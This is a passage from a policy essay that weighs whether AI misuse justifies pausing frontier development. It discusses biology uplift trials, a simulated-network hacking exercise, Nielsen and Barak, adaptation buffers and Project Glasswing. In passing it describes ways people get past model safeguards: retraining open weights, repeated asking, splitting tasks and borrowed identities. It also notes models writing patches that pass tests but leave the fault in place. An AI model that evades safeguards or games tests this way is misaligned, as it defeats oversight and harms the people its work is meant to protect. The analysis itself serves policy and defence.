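In the earlier example, each year of waiting loses 30 million lives. The table shows how deadly a successful attack would have to be for misuse alone to justify a pause, assuming one attempt a year and a rise in the chance of success from 1 to 10 percent.

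| Attempts denied help by safeguards | Expected catastrophes a year | Deaths per catastrophe needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 333 million |
| 50% | 0.055 | 667 million |
| 90% | 0.019 | 3.3 billion |
| 99% | 0.011 | 33 billion |

For comparison, the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed roughly 50 million people. In the last row, the threshold is more deaths than there are people alive, so a pause could be justified there only if an attack might cause extinction and future generations count. The thresholds depend heavily on guesses. If a year's delay would lose 3 million lives instead of 30 million, or if there were ten serious attempts a year, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large.

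The harm therefore has to be enormous. AI-assisted fraud and ordinary hacking may do great damage in total, but far less than these numbers.

Misuse can justify a pause only if new models would also add a lot to what attackers can already do, because a pause does nothing about models already released. Suppose existing models have raised an attack's chance of success from 1 to 7 percent, and the next generation would raise it to 10. A pause then prevents a rise of three percentage points, instead of the nine it would have prevented if existing models had not helped attackers, so an attack would have to kill three times as many people to justify the pause. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and people may get better at using it during the pause.

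Misuse alone can justify a pause only if targeted safeguards also fail. If a developer can refuse dangerous requests and still serve everyone else, a pause gives up the benefits of new models to prevent a danger that is mostly gone.

Lastly, people have to use the pause to build defences. Suppose a dangerous model is ready now and the defences against it need three more years of work. Without a pause, the world is exposed for three years. A one-year pause cuts this to two if the work continues in the meantime, as assumed in the table. If nobody does the work in that year, or if it requires the model that the pause forbids, the world is still exposed for three years, starting a year later.

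### Evidence from biology

An engineered pandemic is the kind of misuse most likely to be deadly enough to justify a pause, since it could spread far from where it began. Researchers have measured how much AI helps beginners with relevant work, and the results depend heavily on whether the beginners worked on a computer or in a laboratory.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight tests. Some could use several of the leading models of mid-2025, and others only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On three of the four tests for which expert scores existed, novices with AI beat the experts, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did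 better than the novices using them.

AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, where the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. A good document can apparently replace some of a model's help.

Zhang and colleagues' most alarming claim is that 89.6 percent of the participants with AI reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the safeguards. But their detailed analysis counts people who gave no indication of difficulty. This is weaker evidence because it would include anyone the model never refused. The participants were also answering test questions, and there is less reason for a model to refuse those than a request for help with an attack.

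The laboratory results are much less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using a harmless virus, the novices attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

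AI did seem to help people get partway. Participants who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

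In the worked case, a 1.4-fold increase would raise the chance of success from 1 to 1.4 percent, far below 10 percent. Even with no safeguards, a pause would have to prevent an attack that killed about 7 billion people to be justified. At the top of the range, the attack would have to kill nearly 2 billion.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on that result. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Small gains can also multiply. A 1.4-fold improvement at each of five independent steps makes success at all five more than five times as likely, although the researchers' estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3. The models are also well over a year old. Novices may be the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions,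 so a small group of competent people with bad intentions might gain much more from AI than the 77 beginners did.

The trial may overstate the danger in other ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, avoid the police or combine the separate tasks into one working process.

The two studies are compatible if AI already supplies much of the knowledge for an attack but little of the manual skill. In that case, lack of knowledge is a weaker barrier than it used to be, but the physical barriers are mostly still in place. Neither study measures how much more a new model would help an attacker than existing models do, which is what matters for a pause.

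### Evidence from hacking

A direct comparison of successive models on cyberattacks shows a large difference. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes an exercise on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had left a weak route for the models to find in earlier exercises, but this time it left none and strengthened the network's security.

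GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its exercises.

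The institute had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones, with no cloud systems or human users. The institute still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this exercise required.

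Tests on real products show a smaller but still substantial improvement. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level.

A pause in July 2026 would have prevented a large increase in hacking ability, so hacking clearly meets the condition that new models must add a lot. The harm is less likely to be large enough. Attackers who shut down hospitals or a power grid could kill many people, but engineers can restore a grid, and malware doesn't infect people as a pathogen does. Hacking could kill hundreds of millions only if it set off something else, such as a nuclear war. By the arithmetic above, cyberattacks alone would rarely justify a pause, even though AI helps with them far more measurably than with biological weapons.

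Safeguards against hacking have also improved. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting round them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 90 percent in the worked case, because an attacker can ask more than once. If each try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting help at least once, while one the company cut off after three tries would have a 23 percent chance. Noticing suspicious customers may therefore matter as much as making each refusal more reliable. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

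### The vulnerable world

One argument for restraint applies whatever current models can do. Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial technologies, and some have been grey, meaning those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's leading example is "easy nukes", nuclear bombs that people could make at home from common materials. Real nuclear bombs turned out to require rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that in advance. If physics had allowed easy nukes, cities might not have survived.

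The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and human motives vary so much that somebody will use any weapon that exists.

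Ordinary safeguards would fail in such a world. Suppose one person in 100 million, or 80 people worldwide, would use an easy weapon of mass destruction in a given year. If AI could give each of them a method that always worked, safeguards that stopped 99 percent of attempts would still let through 0.8 attacks a year.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is incomplete as an argument for a pause. Nobody knows whether there is an undiscovered technology that would by default destroy civilization, or whether the next generation of AI would help anyone discover it. If there is one, a pause only delays its discovery unless the world becomes better able to survive it. Bostrom doubted that people could stop technological development in general. He favoured slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and concluded that a general solution would need much stronger preventive policing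 and global governance. A pause could provide time to build these, but police able to watch everyone closely enough to stop every attacker would also be very useful to anyone seeking autocratic power.

### Nielsen's case against relying on alignment

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the hypothesis to superintelligence and argues that alignment is the wrong thing to focus on. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or out-of-control machines use it. In his view, too much attention to rogue AI has led some people to dismiss the whole danger because they find that scenario implausible, and others to work on alignment believing it is enough.

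Nielsen argues that deep knowledge is inherently dual-use, meaning it serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern medicine and computer chips, but also nuclear weapons, and people could not have had the benefits without the danger. An AI that understands biology well enough to cure diseases will also understand how to cause them. A developer can train it not to share the dangerous part, but Nielsen expects armed forces, open-source groups and people who value truth above all else to set different limits or remove them. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt made an open-weight model far more helpful with pandemic agents by retraining it for only a few hundred dollars. He also thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clearer goal than a set of limits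 that people have to agree on.

Nielsen argues that alignment research makes the danger worse. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began as safety research, but it made chatbots polite enough to sell, contributed to ChatGPT's success and so helped start the present race. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. If he is right about how alignment research adds to the danger, easy alignment would bring dangerous capabilities sooner, because customers and governments would have one less reason to hold back.

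The argument is strong for models that anyone can copy, but weaker for a model that stays on its developer's computers. Esvelt could retrain his model because he had its parameters, whereas a customer who can only send questions has to get past refusals, monitoring and perhaps an identity check. Thieves could still steal the parameters, and other developers may eventually publish an equally capable model, so these protections may be temporary, though they can last long enough to build better ones.

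Nielsen's argument also requires attack to be easier than defence. He points out that nothing guarantees a balance between them, and that simple offensive technologies can be very hard to stop. But defence could also have the advantage, and the dual-use argument alone doesn't show which is easier. In a postscript, he raises a good objection to his own argument. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power would have expected ruin, yet people developed laws and institutions that coped. He replies that it would be foolish to assume governance will improve quickly enough this time.

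The argument also does not directly imply a pause. Nielsen writes "I wish I knew" about what to do instead, and suggests putting effort into defences and better governance outside the AI companies. A pause would help with this if people did that work during it.

### Physical limits and AI-assisted defence

People who trust safeguards can reply that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle to a catastrophic attack. Some of Nielsen's own examples support them. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought there was a very simple way to build a bomb. His remarks prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs, but as far as anyone knows, nobody built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists. According to one historian, it had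 enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens.

These cases show that intent and knowledge are not enough, but neither group had superintelligence. An AI that could find substitutes for scarce materials, or talk an inexperienced person through each practical failure, would weaken the physical barriers too. Aum is also evidence for the first step in the chain, since it was a large organisation that tried to bring about the end of the world.

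Boaz Barak, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, treats hacking separately from biology. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies leave software insecure partly because programmers are expensive and customers pay for new features, and small organisations such as hospitals and city halls cannot afford security staff around the clock. Cheap AI programmers would reduce both problems. AI may eventually let developers prove mathematically that widely used programs work as intended. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the institute that ran the Zero Energy exercise, describes how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect intruders and respond automatically.

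The weak point is the period before defenders catch up. Barak accepts that attackers may adopt AI before defenders do. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, considers it highly likely that AI hacking tools will spread to more states and private groups. It also expects a divide between systems that keep pace with the threat and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The length of that period depends mainly on how quickly organisations fix the flaws that AI finds.

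Barak is less sure who has the advantage with biological weapons. He thinks information matters more for them than for other weapons of mass destruction, because many people may be able to get the equipment. He doesn't expect refusals to block dangerous advice forever, since open-weight models keep improving, but he thinks refusals can "buy time" for other defences. These include early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The first three would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth funding even if nobody attempts an attack.

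Barak and the advocates of a pause both want time to prepare the same defences. He would gain it by limiting what models tell people, whereas a pause would limit how capable models become. His approach keeps the benefits of new models, including their help in designing vaccines. It fails if determined people get past the models' refusals, or if an equally capable open-weight model appears before the defences are ready. A pause would prevent the second failure only if it also bound the developers who would publish such a model, and they may be the least willing to join.

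Barak hopes that well-intentioned people will have far more computing power than attackers, and that this will let them win most contests. That seems plausible for hacking, where a defender can send a patch to millions of machines in a day. More computing power is less reassuring in a pandemic, because a vaccine that is designed faster still has to be tested, manufactured and given to people while the disease spreads.

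Easy alignment improves the case for safeguards, since careful developers could make refusals dependable, but it doesn't restrain developers who don't want safeguards. Misuse alone would justify halting frontier development only if there were evidence that the next models would greatly increase the chance of a successful biological attack, and that their help would reach attackers despite the safeguards. The 2025 laboratory trial did not find an increase nearly that large. But it tested beginners with old models, so a similar trial with trained people and current models could change the answer, and running one would be a much smaller burden than a pause or a mistaken decision.

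Restraint can also be much narrower than a pause on AI. Until recently, some scientists were working towards mirror bacteria, artificial organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. Nielsen recounts that many of the scientists involved jointly published a warning and publicly gave up the work. They stopped one line of research before it produced anything dangerous, while the rest of biology carried on.

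## How fast society can adapt to well-aligned AI

Even AI that does exactly what people tell it may not leave society enough time to develop vaccines, repair software, pass new laws or train people for new careers. A company could replace most of its clerks in a year, while the government might need five years to reform unemployment benefits. Criminals could use AI to imitate customers' voices before banks stop using voices to identify people. No AI system would have malfunctioned in either case, so better alignment would not prevent either problem.

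Easy alignment could even shorten the time society has to adapt. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt AI slowly partly because they don't trust it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. Mistakes like these are one reason for the distrust, and an aligned model could still make them. But if buyers no longer had to worry that a model might deceive them or ignore instructions, they would have one less reason to wait.

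### What adapting involves

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They compare it to preparing for a warmer climate, as opposed to cutting emissions. Society can adapt at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files:

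- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the police can make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can filter suspicious emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them.

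The same approach works when nobody intends harm. For instance, organisations may hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper, until no person can effectively oversee those decisions. A government could ban automating some decisions until the systems have proved reliable, require human review of others, and remove systems that make bad decisions.

To choose and carry out such measures, people go through a cycle of identifying a risk, comparing possible responses, and then putting one into practice and measuring whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to do this. The cycle can be very slow, as when governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

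AI may create new problems before institutions have dealt with the old ones, and some of the damage may be hard to undo. For example, if many people lost their jobs at once, the resulting political turmoil could make it harder to pass laws to help them, so acting early would be much easier than catching up later.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for using the adaptation buffer well in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The buffer is the period before a frontier capability becomes widely available, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. It ends because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly, and for the same reason she doubts that governments can restrict dangerous capabilities indefinitely.

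Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open-weight models, so the buffer ends later, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities sooner, so it starts earlier. She wants governments to use the time for large projects, such as helping power and water companies rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

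Estimates of the buffer's length vary. Toner wrote that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. These estimates measure different things, since a model can be available to the public long before it can run on a home computer. An attacker who can get around a public model's safeguards doesn't have to wait until it can run on one.

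### A worked example

If a dangerous capability spreads widely nine months after it first appears in a frontier model, and the defence against it takes 18 months to build, society is exposed for the nine months in between. The table shows how a six-month change affects this exposure. Months in the table run from the date when the capability would appear if nobody slowed down.

| What changes | Capability appears | Capability spreads | Defence is ready | Months exposed |
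|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Defenders work faster | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| The capability spreads more slowly | 0 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| All developers pause first, defenders wait for the capability | 6 | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| All developers pause first, defenders start at once | 6 | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Only the leader pauses, defenders wait for the capability | 6 | 9 | 24 | 15 |
| Only the leader pauses, defenders start at once | 6 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

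Faster defence and slower spread each cut the exposure to three months. A pause before the capability appears has the same effect only if defenders use the extra time, as in the earlier misuse example.

A pause by the leader alone can make things worse by giving defenders less warning. In the table's scenario, followers reach the capability on their own in month 9. If the leader pauses and reaches it in month 6 instead of month 0, defenders have three months' warning instead of nine. The result is better if followers depend on copying the leader, because the pause then delays them too.

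Developers could also pause just after the leader has built the model. If that pause delayed followers by an extra six months, it would have the same effect as slowing the spread. Defenders would not need to have prepared in advance and could use the new model in their work.

Speeding up defence looks like the best remedy because nobody has to give up a better model, but AI may speed up only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) points out that when one stage of a process gets faster, the remaining stages limit the overall speed. Suppose six of the 18 months go to finding and repairing the weak points, and 12 to testing the repairs and installing them everywhere. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls only to 12.6 months, and society is still exposed for 3.6 months.

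The example also covers only one danger at a time. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months and the same people have to build each defence in turn, society is exposed to the first danger for nine months, the second for 21 and the third for 33. If one appears every 18 months, society is exposed to each for nine months. Slower progress can therefore help even defenders who never prepare in advance, because it stops their backlog from growing. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

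Usually, though, only some systems are exposed. If defenders protect an equal share of systems each month, half are safe by the time the capability spreads. This helps less than it seems to, because attackers look for the unprotected half, but defenders can protect hospitals and power grids first.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could find security flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks.

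Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. By May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all kinds by November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws.

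These figures make the backlog look worse than it is, because most of the findings have not yet reached a maintainer. The fairer comparison is with the 4,866 flaws that maintainers know about but that the list doesn't mark as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). On that basis, about 4 percent have been fixed. The list may also be incomplete. In September it contained 202 fixes, while Anthropic's own dashboard reported 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). It also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

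Some of the flaws are less serious than Anthropic's model rated them. Garrity reports that, among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Even so, if twice as many flaws had been fixed as the November count shows, more than nine in ten reported flaws would still be open.

The main bottleneck seems to be a shortage of people to fix software. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code did far better, using another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Paying more people to maintain open-source software might therefore shorten the time flaws stay unpatched, and cost much less than slowing frontier AI development.

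AI could also write more of the repairs, but somebody has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often closed only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Newer models may do better, but users still have to install the repairs.

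### Cryptography, medicines and jobs

Defenders had a better start in cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. Preparation for quantum computers has thus also helped protect against these weaknesses, and the table's rows with early defenders assume this kind of benefit.

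The companies are also slowing the spread of this knowledge by withholding their methods and not naming the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, but if two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third may soon find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI are giving themselves about seven months at most, and a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff will probably need longer.

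Medicine has some of the longest delays. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, according to Amodei. If the means of making an engineered disease became widespread within nine months, but a defence took seven and a half years, people would be exposed for more than six and a half years, and a one-year pause would make little difference. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines, so planning for emergency approval would probably save more time than any realistic pause would gain.

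Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and computer-generated comparison groups in place of some trial participants. This could shorten drug testing, but as Anthropic observes, no amount of intelligence can show what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

Slow approval also protects people. An AI-designed drug cannot harm millions of patients in its first year if regulators have not yet let anyone sell it. Society largely controls how fast it has to adapt to uses of AI that need official permission, but it has less control over attacks, because attackers don't ask for permission.

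The labour market has so far had more time to adapt. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, finds that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. That is a decline of less than 2 percent a year, even though chatbots suit this work unusually well. Employers can often make cuts of this size by not replacing people who leave. The decline coincided with the rise of chatbots, but they may not have caused all of it.

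Workers have still lost out. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on found other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. If AI removed jobs ten times as fast, many more people would be looking for that work at once, and there would be less of it to find. The present figures are reassuring about the pace of change so far, but they cannot show how well workers would cope with a much faster one.

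Governments can also slow job losses without slowing AI research. Amodei suggests tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and insurance that tops up the wages of people who have to take lower-paid jobs. He accepts that these measures would make the economy somewhat less efficient, but expects the gains from AI to make up for it.

### Slowing down to let society keep up

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one. He added, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if alignment did not require it.

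OpenAI sounded more relaxed in late 2025. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected daily life to "feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress. It called for a "resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, where software, common standards and emergency teams together reduced the danger to a tolerable level. It also warned that ordinary regulation might not be enough if superintelligence spread at unprecedented speed.

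Altman became more worried after the break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he said developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". The break-ins that prompted this remark were partly a failure of control, but his reason for slowing down would apply just as well to perfectly obedient AI, since attackers could use the same abilities on purpose.

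More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They say competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.

Anthropic had called for a similar option on 4 June. In *When AI builds itself*, its research institute said the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Easy alignment would weaken the case for giving alignment research more time, but not the case for giving society more time. Anthropic expects it would slow down if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also expects major changes even if models never improved again, because most organisations have hardly begun to use existing models.

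Critics doubt that Anthropic means it. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of warning about the end of humanity while racing ahead, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the statement was meant to help the company's planned stock market listing. The promise commits Anthropic to little for now, since nobody can verify a slowdown across several countries. That is a reason to judge the company by whether it helps to build a way to verify one, but it doesn't affect whether society needs more time.

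### Learning by exposure

A slowdown may achieve little if people can prepare only for technology they have already used. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI are hard to identify before deployment. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for so long. In 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. The right rule would have been difficult to design before the crash.

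They also think society usually has plenty of time to adapt. Electricity didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If the speed of adoption determines AI's effects, slowing frontier AI development does little to help people adapt.

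The argument is persuasive about jobs, and the call-centre figures fit it. It is weaker for attacks, because a criminal doesn't have to redesign a factory to use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their 2026 essay, where they base their case on whether defenders or attackers gain more from AI. They point out that society responded to computer worms with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to the internet. They admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

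Society can learn by exposure when the first mistakes are survivable and someone can identify their cause. Shopping sites recovered within days, but deaths from an engineered pandemic can't be reversed, and a government overthrown in an AI-assisted coup may not return. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI often contributes to harm much less directly than smoking does, which makes the harm harder to detect.

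People also need time to learn from each generation of models. If a new generation arrives before they have understood the last one, they may learn very little from either. During a pause in building new models, people would still have the existing ones. If adoption lags years behind capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they would have a great deal left to learn from them.

Experience with existing models would teach defenders less about sudden jumps in capability. Months of using GPT-5.6 Sol would not have prepared anyone for GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the simulated company network. When a capability appears this suddenly, defenders need to work with the new model before attackers can. Glasswing gave them that early access, and they discovered the shortage of maintainers while Anthropic was still withholding the model from the public.

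## Restricting dangerous capabilities instead of pausing the frontier

Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public, and kept building stronger models. Someone who trusts alignment but fears misuse has good reason to prefer this approach to a pause, because it gives up only the uses that are dangerous or hard to tell apart from dangerous ones, rather than everything a new model could do.

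The difference can be large. In the earlier worked example, a year's pause lost 30 million lives, and without safeguards, misuse alone justified the pause only if an attack would kill more than about 333 million people. Suppose that a restriction denies help in 90 percent of attempts and loses only 1 percent of the benefits, or 300,000 lives. It prevents 0.081 catastrophes a year, compared with 0.09 for the pause, so it is worthwhile if an attack would kill more than about 3.7 million people.

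The 1 percent is a guess, but most users may lose little. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and as Fable 5.2 to the public. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit help in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3 percent for the vetted version and 74.6 percent for the public one on a test of scientific research tasks. A virologist whose everyday questions look dangerous would lose much more.

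Governments may also find a restriction easier to agree on than a pause. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) expects a voluntary pause to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would rule out. But no government gains when terrorists get those capabilities, and rivals have cooperated to prevent similar threats before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped to secure the uranium and chemical weapons left in Russia.

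### The tools, from the lab to the public

Every restriction on users depends on the developer holding the only copy of the model, so securing the weights comes first. A thief could retrain a stolen model to drop its refusals, and the developer could not see what the thief did with it. Labs can isolate the weights, limit access to them, and hire people to attempt break-ins. These measures keep out most criminals, but an insider can still copy a file, and a foreign government can pressure an employee who visits home. Hendrycks and colleagues would aim to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, and accept that a superpower may get in. They think keeping a superpower out could take years and would drive away foreign researchers American labs rely on. Theft by a superpower may be a tolerable misuse risk because a government that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists, although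 it might publish the weights or have them stolen in turn.

A developer learns which abilities to restrict by testing a model before release. Testers ask the model to carry out dangerous tasks, then try to get past its safeguards. This can stop a company from releasing a dangerous ability by accident. But a company in a hurry can test too little, and users sometimes find abilities that its testers missed. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test models too, since much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is secret.

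A developer can release the model to vetted users first, which gives defenders a head start. An attacker could still get access by stealing an approved user's account or joining an approved organisation, and this risk grows with the number of users. If each organisation had a 0.1 percent chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one did would be about 5 percent with 50 organisations, 18 percent with 200, and close to 100 percent with 100,000. However, the developer can close a stolen account, whereas it cannot shut off a stolen copy of the model.

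The developer of a model that anyone can use can limit misuse by training the model to decline dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and looking for suspicious patterns across conversations. Attackers respond by disguising their purpose or dividing a task into parts that look harmless. Hacking is especially hard to police because a request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such abilities to everyone.

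Identity checks help with that problem by letting a developer answer the same question differently depending on who asks, and ban a person instead of an account. People can get around them with false papers, borrowed identities or front companies, or by using another supplier that doesn't check. Honest users also lose some privacy. Anthropic, for instance, keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor their use.

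None of this works on an open-weight model. Publishing the weights permanently removes the developer's power to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) explains. AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of one such model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking a few more times. A government can forbid developers to publish models above some level of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing any that match an expert virologist, but a developer in a country outside the agreement could ignore it. Limits on publishing also have drawbacks for honest users, who value open-weight models because they can keep their data private, adapt the model and study how it works.

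These tools work best together. Suppose that identity checks turn away 80 percent of attackers, refusals stop 90 percent of the rest, and monitoring catches 70 percent of those who remain. If the three fail independently, only 0.6 percent of attackers get help. But if 5 percent of attackers can use an equally capable open-weight model instead, the share rises to about 5.6 percent, and better refusals will hardly lower it.

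### Plans for enforcing restrictions
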